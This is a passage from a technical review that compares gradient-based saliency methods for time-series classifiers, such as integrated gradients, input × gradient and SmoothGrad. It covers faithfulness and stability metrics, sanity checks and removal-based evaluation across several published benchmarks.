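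Their results suggest roughly how much chance affects infidelity. Two of the other methods, FeatureAblation and FeaturePermutation, have identical values for agreement, max-sensitivity and continuity on all six datasets, so their maps were almost certainly the same. Yet their infidelity on ECG5000 is 0.846 and 0.795, a difference four times the gap between the best and worst of the three gradient methods on that dataset. On the other datasets with usable precision, the three gradient methods differ by more than FeatureAblation and FeaturePermutation do, so chance may not explain everything. FaceDetection is excluded from this comparison because its values have only two significant digits.

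Expanding the square shows why such different maps can have nearly equal infidelity. Let $P$ be the change that the map predicts and $\Delta$ the change that occurs:

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[P\Delta] + \mathbb{E}[P^2]$$

The first term does not depend on the map. If the predicted changes are much smaller than the actual ones, this term makes up almost the whole score. That seems to be the case here. On UWave, all 12 methods score between 11.36 and 11.75, including KernelShap, whose maps had little in common with those of the others. Low infidelity in this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a map is faithful.

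Captum offers a remedy, which is off by default. The option `normalize` multiplies the predictions by the single factor that fits the actual changes best. Substituting that factor gives

$$\text{INFD}_{\text{norm}} = \mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]\,(1 - r^2), \qquad r = \frac{\mathbb{E}[P\Delta]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[P^2]\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]}}$$

Dividing by $\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]$ gives the share of the squared output change that the map fails to predict, regardless of the size of its scores. The option doesn't fix the unit problem, because each score contains a different reading and a single factor cannot remove them all. Reversing all the signs in a map also leaves the value unchanged, because $r$ is squared.

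The kind of perturbation matters at least as much. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial that Mercier and colleagues cite, allows both small random noise and steps towards a baseline. Mercier and colleagues report using 100 perturbations but don't give their kind or size. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) show how large the effect can be. For one image network and ten images, they report an infidelity of 2.8433 for IG with the multiplication by the input and 0.0001 without it. But they tested the first version with the full step from input to baseline and the second with slight noise, which hardly changes the output, so the two values can't be used to judge which map is more faithful.

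Their results also show that the network's output affects the infidelity score. When they randomized the weights of the last layer, infidelity fell from 2.8433 to 0.0643 for the first version and by a similar factor for the second. The maps seemed much more faithful after this change, probably because the network's output varied less. For the same reason, UWave's infidelity of about 11.5 does not mean that its maps are worse than FaceDetection's, which scored 0.0014.

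### Stability under small noise

Integrated gradients (IG) has the lowest max-sensitivity of the three methods on Anomaly, ECG5000 and FaceDetection. Input × gradient has the lowest on CharacterTrajectories and UWave, and saliency has the lowest on FordA. The gaps are large on the three datasets where IG is lowest. On ECG5000, for example, its max-sensitivity is 0.046, compared with 0.184 for saliency. On the other three datasets, the lowest and highest values differ by no more than about 20%.

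Captum's function divides the change in a map by the size of the original map, so larger scores alone do not raise the result. If Mercier and colleagues used this function, a value of 0.184 means that the largest change found was 18.4% of the saliency map's original size. By default, Captum tries only 10 random perturbations, each changing every reading by up to 0.02.

Mercier and colleagues describe these values as the sensitivity of a single sample, apparently one recording per dataset. The ranking can reverse from one input to another, as it did with the saturated detector, so one recording is a poor basis for a general claim. The large gaps suggest that IG may be more stable, but the small ones provide almost no evidence.

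Dynamask, one of the other methods, had a max-sensitivity of zero, the best possible value, on every dataset. It learns a mask that pushes each score towards 0 or 1, so slight noise did not change its maps. A user who chose a method by max-sensitivity alone would have picked Dynamask, but on FaceDetection it needed all of the readings to restore 90% of the predictions.

### Smoothness and running time

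Mercier and colleagues define continuity as the average absolute difference between the scores of neighbouring time steps in the same channel. It measures how jagged a single map is, not how much the map changes when the input does. They include it because smooth maps are easier for people to read. Saliency has the worst continuity on all six datasets, with values between 1.4 and 2.8 times those of the other two methods. Input × gradient and IG have similar values on every dataset.

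This result is limited in two ways. First, a jagged map can be correct. On Anomaly, a single point may decide the class, and a faithful map should then have a sharp peak. Second, the value depends on how the researchers scaled the maps. If they rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1, they would have halved the differences between neighbouring scores in a signed map that ran from −1 to 1, but not in an absolute map that already ran from 0 to 1. This could account for much of saliency's deficit, though not all of it on ECG5000, where its value is more than twice that of either other method.

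Saliency, input × gradient and IG all scored a recording quickly on an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, with little difference between them. IG needs many more passes through the network than the other two, but a graphics card can run many of them at the same time. Methods that remove readings one by one are slower, and they take longer as recordings grow. A FaceDetection recording has 8,928 readings, and Mercier and colleagues report that this dataset took 41 times as long as Anomaly.

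### Maps from shuffled labels

Mercier and colleagues ran the shuffled-label test on CharacterTrajectories. The network trained on shuffled labels learned them almost perfectly but failed on the test set. Its maps had rank correlations of only 0.05 to 0.2 with those of the properly trained network. The correlations for input × gradient and IG were about three times as high as those for saliency. The researchers report similar results on the other datasets.

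Mercier and colleagues also randomized the trained network's weights, both one layer at a time and cumulatively from either end. Randomizing a single layer was enough to make the maps of all three methods largely unrelated to the originals. Guided backpropagation was the only one of the 12 methods whose maps changed little until the randomization reached the lower layers.

The low correlations count in favour of all three methods, because their maps clearly depend on what the network has learned. The threefold gap in saliency's favour may only reflect the recording, since input × gradient and IG multiply both networks' gradients by the same readings.

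### Does the shared input explain the gap?

Adebayo and colleagues tested this idea without a network. They multiplied a photograph by two unrelated random vectors in place of gradients and compared the products. The products were similar because the photograph dominated them. They conclude that if the gradients are noisy, methods of this kind may mostly return the input.

For signals, the shared input can explain the gap if Mercier and colleagues compared absolute scores, but not if they compared signed scores and the gradients were independent of the readings. Suppose the readings and the two networks' gradients are independent Gaussian numbers with a mean of zero. The absolute values of the two input × gradient maps then have a Pearson correlation of 0.39, even though the gradients are unrelated, because a large reading tends to give a large score in both maps. The signed maps have a correlation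 of zero, because each gradient is as likely to reverse a reading's sign as to keep it.

Captum's defaults could also produce the gap through a different mechanism. Suppose the signed gradients of the two networks have a correlation of 0.2. Multiplying both by the same independent readings leaves it at 0.2, but Captum takes absolute values of the gradients for saliency, which lowers it to about 0.035. Input × gradient would then appear almost six times as dependent on the data, although the multiplication had no effect on the correlation. These are Pearson correlations of idealized numbers, so they do not predict the published values. They do show that the comparison needs to treat signs the same way for every method.

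Guided backpropagation does not multiply by the input, but its correlation after label shuffling was also about three times that of saliency, so multiplication is not the only way to get such a result. According to theoretical work cited by Adebayo and colleagues, guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input, so the recording may still be the cause of both higher correlations.

One example from Anomaly fits the idea of a dominant input. For a recording with a single peak, IG still highlighted the peak in a network trained on shuffled labels, while the other methods' maps became much worse. Because the peak is an extreme reading and IG multiplies the gradient by the reading's distance from zero, even a fairly arbitrary gradient could rank the peak highest. The network may instead have used the peak to memorise the recording, in which case the map was right, but one recording isn't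 enough to tell which explanation is correct.

Saliency's low correlation is not necessarily a merit either, since noisy maps change too. Binder et al. (2022) show that randomizing a network from the top layer down even favours methods with noisy gradients, and the same reasoning applies to shuffled labels. KernelShap, for example, also had a low correlation after label shuffling, but its max-sensitivity on CharacterTrajectories was 0.94. Its map changed by almost its own length when the recording hardly changed, so two such maps would differ even for the same network.

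A better test would run each method with and without the multiplication and keep everything else the same. Kokhlikyan and colleagues did this for IG on images and text. As they randomized an image network, the maps with the multiplication kept about twice as much structural similarity (an index that compares local patterns) to the originals as the maps without it. But rank correlation fell to nearly zero for both versions as soon as they randomized the last layer. On text, both versions quickly lost their similarity to the original maps. The researchers suggest this is because word vectors have less visible structure than images, and because they summed the scores within each word, so positive and negative scores cancelled.

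Heartbeats and pen strokes have recognisable shapes, so their maps may mislead a user who judges by eye as easily as maps of photographs do. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing the maps with and without multiplication by the input, which Captum's IG allows with one setting. If a peak disappears without the multiplication, it ranked highly because the reading was large. The ranking may still be correct, since a large reading can contribute a lot, but in that case the map alone is weak evidence that the network responds to peaks.

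### The same datasets with another network

All of these results come from one architecture. In *TimeREISE*, Mercier, Dengel and Ahmed (2022) later repeated several of the tests with InceptionTime, a convolutional network that uses filters of different lengths side by side. They covered 17 datasets, including the original six, but IG was the only one of the three methods they tested.

Mercier and colleagues could not rank the methods by infidelity in their second study. Their first paper had reported that gradient-based methods did well on this measure. The second study used 1,000 perturbations instead of 100, and the averages of its six methods ranged only from 4.684 to 4.695, with no significant difference.

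Max-sensitivity values changed considerably. IG's value rose from 0.046 to 0.122 on ECG5000 and fell from 0.042 to 0.014 on FaceDetection. This time, the researchers used a different network and a different sample, with 100 recordings per dataset and 10 perturbations of each, so the cause is unclear. Shifts of this size are larger than the gaps between the three methods on CharacterTrajectories, FordA and UWave. On ECG5000, the shift is also larger than IG's original lead over input × gradient, though smaller than its lead over saliency. As before, methods that remove readings or whole windows were more stable on average than IG.

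UWave shows how much the network can affect a ranking. With AlexNet, IG needed 12% of the readings to restore 90% of the predictions, while FeatureAblation needed 26% and Occlusion 33%. In the second study, the researchers inserted readings in the same way and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where higher is better. IG scored 0.145, the lowest of the six methods, compared with 0.424 for FeatureAblation and 0.467 for Occlusion. The two measures differ, but a reversal this large suggests that IG's good result on UWave was specific to AlexNet.

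The second study has no such check for the advantage of input × gradient over saliency. That advantage is still the most consistent result for the three methods, since it appears on all six datasets and has a clear mechanism in the insertion test. The benchmark gives no comparable reason to prefer IG to input × gradient. To reach 95% agreement, IG needed fewer readings on four datasets and input × gradient needed fewer on two. Apart from Anomaly, the largest gap was on FaceDetection, where IG needed 81% of the readings and input × gradient needed 36%.

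## Stability under noise, within a class and across overlapping windows

Mercier and colleagues measured max-sensitivity on six datasets, but this metric covers only how a map changes when slight noise is added to a single recording. Maps can also differ between two recordings of the same class, or change when the same stretch of signal moves to another place in the input. A method may be stable in one of these senses and unstable in another.

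### Nine methods and six measures

Löffler and colleagues compared nine methods, including saliency, IG and SmoothGrad but not input × gradient, in 729 experiments. For classification, they trained a fully convolutional network (FCN) and a temporal convolutional network (TCN) on six datasets from the UCR archive, a public collection of time series. IG used a zero baseline and 60 steps, and SmoothGrad averaged 60 noisy copies of each recording.

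They scored every method on six properties:

- **Sanity:** how much the map changes in the weight randomization test.
- **Faithfulness:** the result of their removal test, for single readings and for whole stretches, with the test set's average at those time steps as the replacement.
- **Class sensitivity:** how much the maps for the most likely and the least likely class differ. The researchers use cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite maps, so lower is better.
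- **Robustness:** the max-sensitivity under small noise, averaged over recordings.
- **Stability within a class:** the distance between the maps of different recordings after dynamic time warping, which stretches the time axis to line up similar shapes. The maps (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) have a distance of zero.
- **Localization:** how much of a labelled stretch gets high scores, for networks that classify every time step.

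The researchers show most of their scores only as plots, so readers can see which method scored higher but not by exactly how much. Saliency and IG both did well on sanity. Saliency, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a linear model to the outputs for altered copies of the recording) were less robust to noise. The researchers don't list IG among either the robust or the fragile methods. On FordA, which both studies used, Mercier and colleagues had found saliency slightly more stable than IG.

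IG's maps were very stable within a class, but its maps for the most and least likely classes of the same recording were also similar. In tests that removed single readings, IG was less faithful than average, while saliency and SmoothGrad were about average.

For the TCN on FordB, a second set of engine recordings, a random map had a surprisingly high faithfulness score of 0.57, and Löffler and colleagues conclude that the other methods' scores are not fully reliable either. Their formula negates an average probability, so its result can't be positive and 0.57 must be a rescaled value. It can be used to compare the random map with the other methods, but it doesn't show how far the probability fell. In the same example, saliency, IG and LIME had the highest scores for sanity and faithfulness, so IG's below-average result does not apply to every dataset. The researchers then rejected IG because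 of its low class sensitivity and kept saliency and LIME.

### Does the baseline bias IG?

Besides IG's low faithfulness, Löffler and colleagues suggest that a bias from the baseline could explain its stability within a class and its similar maps for different classes. They used only one baseline, so their experiments do not test the idea.

This explanation is most plausible for stability within a class. With a zero baseline, IG multiplies the average gradient by the recording. If the recordings in a class look alike, their maps will share some of that shape even when the gradients differ. The warping distance also doubles when all scores double, so the ranking depends on how the researchers scaled the maps.

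The explanation works less well for class sensitivity. Let $g^A$ and $g^B$ be the average gradients for two classes. With a zero baseline, the cosine similarity of their IG maps is

$$\frac{\sum x_{i,t}^2\, g^A_{i,t}\, g^B_{i,t}}{\sqrt{\sum (x_{i,t}\, g^A_{i,t})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum (x_{i,t}\, g^B_{i,t})^2}}$$

In the similarity between two classes' input-times-gradient maps, the readings appear only as squares, so they act as weights. If the gradients are Gaussian with a mean of zero, and independent of the readings and of each other, the similarity for long recordings is close to 0 for signed maps and 0.64 for absolute ones, with or without multiplying by the recording. The multiplication therefore makes the maps more alike only if the two classes' gradients agree more at large readings than elsewhere. Integrated gradients could also make the maps more alike by averaging the gradients along a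 path from the same flat signal.

The choice of output and the treatment of signs could also affect the averages considerably, because three of the six datasets have two classes. In a two-class task, the softmax probabilities add up to 1, so their gradients are exact opposites. For saliency, input × gradient and IG, signed maps of the two probabilities therefore have a similarity of −1, the best possible value, and absolute maps have a similarity of 1, the worst.

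Input × gradient would have helped separate the possible causes, because it multiplies by the input without integrating along a path. IG without its multiplication step would isolate the effect of the path. Running both, and repeating IG with another baseline, could show which part makes the maps alike.

### The same signal in three positions

Monitoring systems often cut a long signal into overlapping windows and classify each one separately. The same reading then appears in several saliency maps, and users may expect the readings that two windows share to be ranked in the same order in both maps. Balestra, Li and Müller simulated such windows with five single-channel datasets in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* (2023). They placed each recording at the start, middle or end of a four-channel frame five thirds as long as the recording,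 and filled the rest with random noise. They trained each network on all three versions.

They then compared how a method ranked the recording's readings in each position. Their main measure was Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of readings in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. For IG on Power Demand, a dataset of electricity use, τ was 0.85 with an LSTM, 0.06 with a TCN and 0.03 with a Transformer, so about 93%, 53% and 51% of the pairs kept their order, compared with 50% for random rankings.

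IG was the only one of the three gradient methods in the study. The other two methods alter readings and record the change in the output. Feature ablation replaces a reading with a reference value, and feature permutation replaces it with a value from another recording. Averaged over the five datasets, τ was:

| Network | IG | Feature ablation | Feature permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
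| TCN | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Transformer | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

Balestra and colleagues attribute the high agreement for the LSTM to its reliance on the last time steps, which gives later readings higher scores in every position. This agreement does not mean that the maps were good, because a map that rose from the first step to the last regardless of the signal would have a τ of 1.

They also measured how many of the recording's readings were among the top-ranked cells of the whole frame. For the LSTM on Power Demand, feature permutation had a τ of 0.94 but placed at most 4% of the readings among those cells. IG placed between 17% and 27% there. The recording fills 15% of the frame, so a random ranking would put about 15% of the readings there if the number of top-ranked cells equals the number of readings. IG's ranking was very consistent but only slightly better than chance at locating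 the signal.

### Is it the method or the model?

The disagreement seems to come mainly from the models. All three methods work differently, yet all had much lower agreement on the TCN and the Transformer than on the LSTM. Feature ablation is especially informative because its scores are measured changes in the output. If moving the recording changes which readings have the largest effect, a map that ranked the readings the same way in every position would be wrong about the effect of removing a single reading in at least one position.

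A low τ may also exaggerate the disagreement, because τ counts every pair of readings equally. Suppose only 5 of a recording's 80 readings matter, and a method always ranks those 5 at the top in the same order. If the other 75 have scores near zero and change places at random, τ averages only about 0.12. The TCN's values are close to this, so its maps might still agree on the few readings that matter. Comparing the top-ranked readings between positions would show whether they do.

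In a second test, Balestra and colleagues swapped the recording's channel with a noise channel. They call a map robust if its scores move with the channel, which is different from robustness to noise. IG's average τ was 0.87 for the LSTM, 0.17 for the TCN and 0.33 for the Transformer. However, they trained separate networks on the original and swapped data, so the results also reflect differences between training runs. They could have measured those differences by training two networks on the same data from different starting weights. Even so, IG's rankings on the TCN and the Transformer agreed more after swapping and retraining than after moving the recording within the frame of a single network.

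Löffler and colleagues found only small differences between their two networks, an FCN and a TCN, but both were convolutional. They left LSTMs out of the classification tests because early trials gave noisy or vanishing saliency. The choice of dataset affected the scores much more than the choice of network. Dropout and penalties on large weights, both commonly used to limit overfitting, also had large but inconsistent effects on faithfulness.

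How a network is trained can change which method is more stable. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) measures the share of a map's eight top-ranked inputs that stay in the top eight during an attack on the ranking. It uses tabular data, not time series. With ordinary training, saliency kept 87.6% and IG 71.8% on Adult, a set of census records. On COMPAS, a set of criminal records, saliency kept 84.2% and IG 94.7%. After adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs designed to mislead it, IG fell to 82.4% on COMPAS, while saliency stayed at 84.2%.

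### When smoothing improves both

The instability may come from the model, but users can still average it out with SmoothGrad. Yeh and colleagues prove that this limits max-sensitivity. Let $\phi_k$ be the average of a map $\phi$ over nearby inputs $z$, with weights $k(x, z)$. Then

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(\phi_k, x, r) \le \int \text{SENS}_{\max}(\phi, z, r)\, k(x, z)\, dz$$

This follows because the change in an average cannot exceed the average size of the changes. For infidelity, they prove a similar bound:

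$$\text{INFD}(\phi_k, x) \le \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}} \int \text{INFD}(\phi, z)\, k(x, z)\, dz$$

Both constants concern the errors from using a nearby input's map to predict how the output at $x$ responds to a perturbation. $C_1$ measures how much the model's response varies between nearby inputs, relative to the size of those errors, so it is small if the map varies much more than the model does. $C_2$ is the share of the squared error that remains after averaging, so it is small if the nearby maps' errors are in different directions. If $C_1$ is 0.04 and $C_2$ is below 0.6, the smoothed map has a lower infidelity than the nearby maps have on average.

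Yeh and colleagues state the theorem for $C_1$ up to about 0.71, but the denominator is negative when $C_1$ is above 0.25, so the bound cannot hold there. The triangle inequality gives a slightly better denominator, $(1 - \sqrt{C_1})^2$, which works for any $C_1$ below 1.

SmoothGrad can make an attribution both more stable and more faithful, as the event detector from the worked example shows. Suppose the sum of the detector's two samples is just below 1, where the output stops rising, and the evaluator perturbs both samples with Gaussian noise that has a standard deviation of 0.1. About half of the perturbations lower the sum and the output. The rest raise the sum but barely change the output. The plain gradient of (1, 1) predicts the change in output correctly for the first half but not for the second, which gives an infidelity of about 0.01. SmoothGrad with the same noise gives an attribution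 of about (0.5, 0.5) and an infidelity of 0.005. It is also more stable at this point, as the worked example showed.

Yeh and colleagues derive a general formula for the map with the lowest infidelity, which is a weighted average of integrated gradients. For zero-mean Gaussian perturbations, integration by parts reduces this map to SmoothGrad with the same noise. In that case, the most faithful map is already smoothed, so keeping the plain gradient does not lower infidelity.

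### When smoothing costs faithfulness

The plain gradient is more accurate than SmoothGrad when the user wants to know the effect of perturbations much smaller than the smoothing noise. With samples of (0.65, 0.24), the detector's sum is 0.89 and its gradient is (1, 1), which is exact for any small change. SmoothGrad with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives about (0.78, 0.78) because some of the noisy copies land where the detector's output is flat, so it underestimates the effect of every small change by 22%.

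SmoothGrad is also less stable than the plain gradient here. Adding 0.02 to the first sample leaves the plain gradient at (1, 1) but lowers the smoothed scores to about 0.74. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares SmoothGrad with the average max-sensitivity of nearby inputs, not with the plain gradient's value at the same input. The smoothing noise should therefore match the size of the changes that matter, such as a sensor's known measurement error.

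On photographs, moderate smoothing improved most results. Yeh and colleagues report that on the ImageNet photo collection, SmoothGrad lowered the max-sensitivity of input × gradient from 1.16 to 0.59 and that of IG from 0.93 to 0.48. Infidelity fell only from 0.25 to 0.24 for input × gradient and from 0.24 to 0.23 for IG, so the gain was almost entirely in stability.

*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) reports that MeTFA, another stabilizing technique, slightly worsened the usual removal and insertion scores of two attribution methods, ScoreCAM and RISE, but clearly improved their faithfulness on versions of those tests that account for noise. As with the detector, the result depended on whether the test used one exact input or the inputs around it.

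### Why SmoothGrad did badly on time series

Löffler and colleagues found low robustness for SmoothGrad, which seems to conflict with the theorem. They suspect that the added noise may build up and make the maps diverge. A more specific possible explanation is that SmoothGrad averages over a limited number of noisy copies, whereas the theorem applies only to an exact average or to maps that use the same noise signals before and after the perturbation. If the software draws new noise for each map, two maps of the same recording will differ.

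For the detector, this random difference can be larger than the real one. When the samples change from (0.75, 0.24) to (0.77, 0.24), exact SmoothGrad scores fall by about 0.06. With 60 copies, each score is the fraction of copies that land on the slope, and its standard error is about 0.06. The difference between two such maps has a standard deviation of about 0.09, even if the recording has not changed. Max-sensitivity increases the error further because it keeps the largest difference found over many trials. Reusing the same 60 noise signals for every map would remove this error without extra computation.

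SmoothGrad was also unstable within a class. Löffler and colleagues suggest that it may concentrate a recording's scores on a feature that other recordings in the class lack. If so, averaging over more noisy copies would not make the scores more consistent within the class.

### Should a map be stable when the model is not?

Löffler and colleagues take this question from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who distinguish two uses of a map. An engineer debugging a model needs the exact map, including its jumps. The parts that stay the same are more useful to someone who wants to understand the model in general, or the process behind the data. At the detector's kink, the plain gradient suits the engineer because the slope does drop from 1 to 0. The smoothed gradient describes how the detector behaves on average when the readings contain noise.

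A stability score for the map alone cannot separate an erratic method from an erratic model. Relative output stability addresses this by comparing the change in the map with the change in the model's class scores, so lower values are better. Bhusal and colleagues used it in 2026 to compare saliency and IG on three image datasets. They also measured faithfulness with ROAD, a removal test in which higher is better. With ordinary training, the results were:

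| Dataset | Relative output stability, saliency | Relative output stability, IG | ROAD, saliency | ROAD, IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST (clothing) | 11.03 | 7.26 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 4.25 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| ImageNette | 2.74 | 5.56 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

IG was more faithful on all three datasets, but it was more stable only on FMNIST and less stable on the other two. Löffler and colleagues likewise found no meaningful correlation between robustness and faithfulness on time series, so neither score can be used as a proxy for the other.

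Adversarial training made the maps of both methods more similar under input noise, but their relative output stability became worse on all three datasets. On FMNIST, for example, saliency's value rose from 11.03 to 13.12. This may be partly because the measure takes the change in the map relative to the change in the output, and adversarial training makes the output change less. The retrained network is also a different, less accurate model, with accuracy on ImageNette down from 96.3% to 70.8%, so its steadier maps do not explain the original network.

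Löffler and colleagues recommend testing the stability of the attribution map and the model together, and relying less on the map if the model itself is not robust. For a monitoring system, that means moving the window by a few steps and checking whether the prediction changes as well as the map. If both change, the map's instability may accurately reflect the model's.

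## What replaces a removed data point

A removal test must replace each removed reading with another value, because a network built for 500 readings cannot run on 499. Ismail and colleagues drew new background values, Löffler and colleagues used the test set's average at the same time step, and Mercier and colleagues started from a signal of zeros. Any of these can produce a recording that no sensor would. If an evaluator sets the three highest samples of a heartbeat to zero, its main spike gets a notch in the middle, a shape that was not in the training data. The class probability may then fall because the samples carried information, or because the new shape differs from the training data. The second cause is called distribution shift, and an ordinary removal test cannot separate the two.

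### Two detectors that agree on every real recording

The event detector from the worked example shows how much this can matter. Suppose its two samples never differ by more than 2 in any real recording. A second detector subtracts a penalty for larger differences:

$$g(a, b) = f(a, b) - \text{ReLU}(|a - b| - 2)$$

The penalty is zero for every real recording, so the two detectors give the same output on every training and test example. For an event of (3, 2.5), both return 1. Their attributions are also identical: (0, 0) for saliency and input × gradient, and about (0.55, 0.45) for IG with a zero baseline.

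If an evaluator replaces either sample with zero, the first detector still returns 1. The second returns 0.5 when $a$ is replaced and 0 when $b$ is replaced. The test therefore shows no effect of single samples in the first detector and ranks $b$ above $a$ in the second, although both detectors treat real events the same way. The second detector's output really does drop, which matters to an engineer who expects a sensor to fail, but the drop is irrelevant to how the detector recognises events.

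IG has a related weakness, because the signals on its path from the baseline are artificial too. If the evaluator replaces removed points with IG's baseline value, the test and the method use the same artificial signal, which may give IG an advantage.

### Retraining on the altered data

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy for images called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The evaluator removes the top-ranked inputs from every training and test example, trains a new network on what is left, and measures how much accuracy falls. The new network is trained on examples with the same kind of gaps as the test examples, so the gaps no longer put the test examples outside its training distribution.

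Turbé and colleagues object that the retrained network may use different readings from the network that the maps explain. Suppose $b$ almost always equals $a$, and the original network uses only $a$. A correct map gives $a$ the entire score. When the evaluator removes $a$ and retrains, the new network learns to use $b$ and is just as accurate, so the correct map appears to have marked an unimportant sample. If a map wrongly marks both samples, removing them causes a large fall in accuracy. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the class remains in the data, not which readings the original network used. It also takes a lot of computation, since comparing three methods at nine levels of removal requires training 27 new networks.

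### Training on corrupted recordings

In every training batch, Turbé and colleagues replaced a random share of the time steps, up to 80%, with Gaussian noise, in blocks of one to seven steps. They then explained this same network and tested it by replacing readings with the same kind of noise.

Their test ranks the readings with positive scores and replaces them from the highest down, in stages from 5% to 100% of those readings. At each stage, they record the relative fall in the class probability $S$:

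$$\tilde{S} = \frac{S(X) - S(\bar{X})}{S(X)}$$

where $\bar{X}$ is the corrupted recording. The first metric, $\text{AUC}_{\text{top}}$, is the area under the curve of this fall against the share of all readings replaced. Once all positively scored readings are gone, the curve continues as a flat line, which rewards compact maps. If a map gives positive scores to only 20% of the readings and replacing them lowers the probability by 90%, the flat part alone contributes 0.72 to the area.

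The second metric also considers the reverse order, in which replacing the lowest positive scores first should do little damage:

$$\text{F1} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{top}}\,(1 - \text{AUC}_{\text{bottom}})}{\text{AUC}_{\text{top}} + (1 - \text{AUC}_{\text{bottom}})}$$

Turbé and colleagues describe it as a harmonic mean, but the formula lacks the usual factor of 2, so a perfect score is 0.5 instead of 1.

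They used three datasets. The first is synthetic, with six channels of 500 steps. Two randomly chosen channels each contain a short burst of waves, and the class depends on whether the two burst frequencies add up to at least 60. A network therefore has to recognise patterns in time and combine two channels. The second is FordA, the engine recordings that Mercier and colleagues also used. The third is a set of 6,877 twelve-lead ECGs, each reduced to an average heartbeat, of which 1,857 show right bundle branch block, a conduction fault.

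On each dataset, the researchers trained a convolutional network (CNN), a Transformer and a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the series in both directions. They compared integrated gradients (IG) with DeepLift, three SHAP variants and Shapley value sampling, which estimates Shapley scores by replacing readings in random orders. They did not include saliency or input × gradient. IG's baseline was the average of the recordings at each time step.

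| Network and dataset | IG, $\text{AUC}_{\text{top}}$ | Random scores | Best of the other five | IG's rank of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, synthetic | 0.480 | 0.302 | 0.554 | 2 |
| LSTM, FordA | 0.364 | 0.181 | 0.380 | 2 |
| LSTM, ECG | 0.326 | 0.088 | 0.348 | 2 |
| CNN, synthetic | 0.659 | 0.312 | 0.757 | 4 |
| CNN, FordA | 0.485 | 0.214 | 0.499 | 3 |
| CNN, ECG | 0.313 | 0.047 | 0.465 | 4 |
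| Transformer, synthetic | 0.929 | 0.407 | 0.943 | 3 |
| Transformer, FordA | 0.438 | 0.248 | 0.650 | 2 |
| Transformer, ECG | 0.581 | 0.156 | 0.619 | 3 |

IG did much better than random scores everywhere, but it never came first. It also ranked between second and fourth by F1, with values from 0.130 to 0.301. Shapley value sampling had the highest area in every row except the CNN on ECGs, though it tied for highest for the Transformer on the synthetic data. This may be partly because the method, like the test, replaces readings and records the output. It also needs the most computation of the six methods. Some of IG's ranks depend on tiny margins. On FordA with the CNN, for example, the methods in second, third and fourth place scored 0.487, 0.485 and 0.483.

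Turbé and colleagues argue that distribution shift can no longer explain the falls in probability. That claim is a little too strong, because the training gaps fell at random, whereas the test gaps cluster on the readings that a map ranks highest. In the synthetic data, removing those readings can erase both wave bursts completely and leave the background intact. Random gaps would almost never do that, so the network was trained on noise-filled gaps but rarely, if ever, on gaps arranged this way.

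The procedure also requires control over training. Using it to check the maps of a finished network means training a second network, which may rely on different readings because it has learned to cope with gaps.

Adding saliency would also be difficult because the test uses only positive scores, and an absolute saliency map has a positive score for nearly every reading. The last stage of the test would replace almost the whole recording, exceeding the 80% limit used in training, while the test of a signed IG map would stop much earlier. A fair comparison would require replacing the same fixed share of readings for both maps.

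### Scores as shares of the prediction

Turbé and colleagues also tested whether the sizes of the scores, and not only their order, reflect how much each reading affects the prediction. If they do, replacing the top readings that hold 30% of a map's total positive score should cause 30% of the fall that comes from replacing all positively scored readings. This did not hold for any of the methods. A reading with a score of 0.1 out of a total of 1 mattered more than one with a score of 0.05, but it did not necessarily account for a tenth of the prediction.

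In the detector's strong event, removing the sample with 75% of the IG score had no effect on the output. This does not conflict with the completeness of IG, which fixes only the sum of the attributions. IG maps are therefore safer to read as rankings than as percentages.

### Falls that differ between recordings

The scores above are averages over a test set, but a doctor looking at an ECG wants to know whether the map for that one patient is right. Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024), in *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*, examined how much the fall in class probability varies between recordings. When they replaced the 15% of readings ranked highest by Deep SHAP in a set of synthetic recordings, the class probability fell by 66% on average. Of four recordings they show, two had a large fall, and their top-ranked readings lay on the wave burst that determines the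 class. The other two had almost no fall, and their top-ranked readings were scattered over the whole series.

Wei and colleagues used the same six methods and three types of network, with one synthetic and 20 public datasets. They summarize the spread of the falls with two standard statistics, where $\kappa_i$ is the average of the $i$-th power of each fall's distance from the mean:

$$\text{skewness} = \frac{\kappa_3}{\kappa_2^{3/2}}, \qquad \text{excess kurtosis} = \frac{\kappa_4}{\kappa_2^2} - 3$$

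Skewness is negative if most recordings have a large fall and a few have a much smaller one. Kurtosis is high if most falls are similar in size and a few are very different. Wei and colleagues call a method robust if its falls have strongly negative skewness and high kurtosis. This differs from robustness to noise, because they compare different recordings rather than slightly perturbing one.

Skewness and kurtosis don't measure how large the falls are. If the probability falls by 90% in 99 recordings and not at all in one, the skewness is about −9.8 and the excess kurtosis about 95. Both values are the same if it falls by only 20% in the 99 recordings, although the map has found far less. Similarly, KernelShap had a high kurtosis score on noisy synthetic data because nearly all the falls were close to zero. Wei and colleagues therefore advise checking the average fall first and using the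 two statistics only for methods that pass.

On the public datasets, Deep SHAP was the best and most consistent method for CNNs, and Shapley value sampling was for LSTMs and Transformers. IG's results on LSTMs and Transformers varied a lot between datasets. Wei and colleagues conclude that IG, DeepLift and two of the SHAP variants found the important readings in some datasets and missed them in others. IG may therefore not rank as high on other datasets as it did on the three used by Turbé and colleagues.

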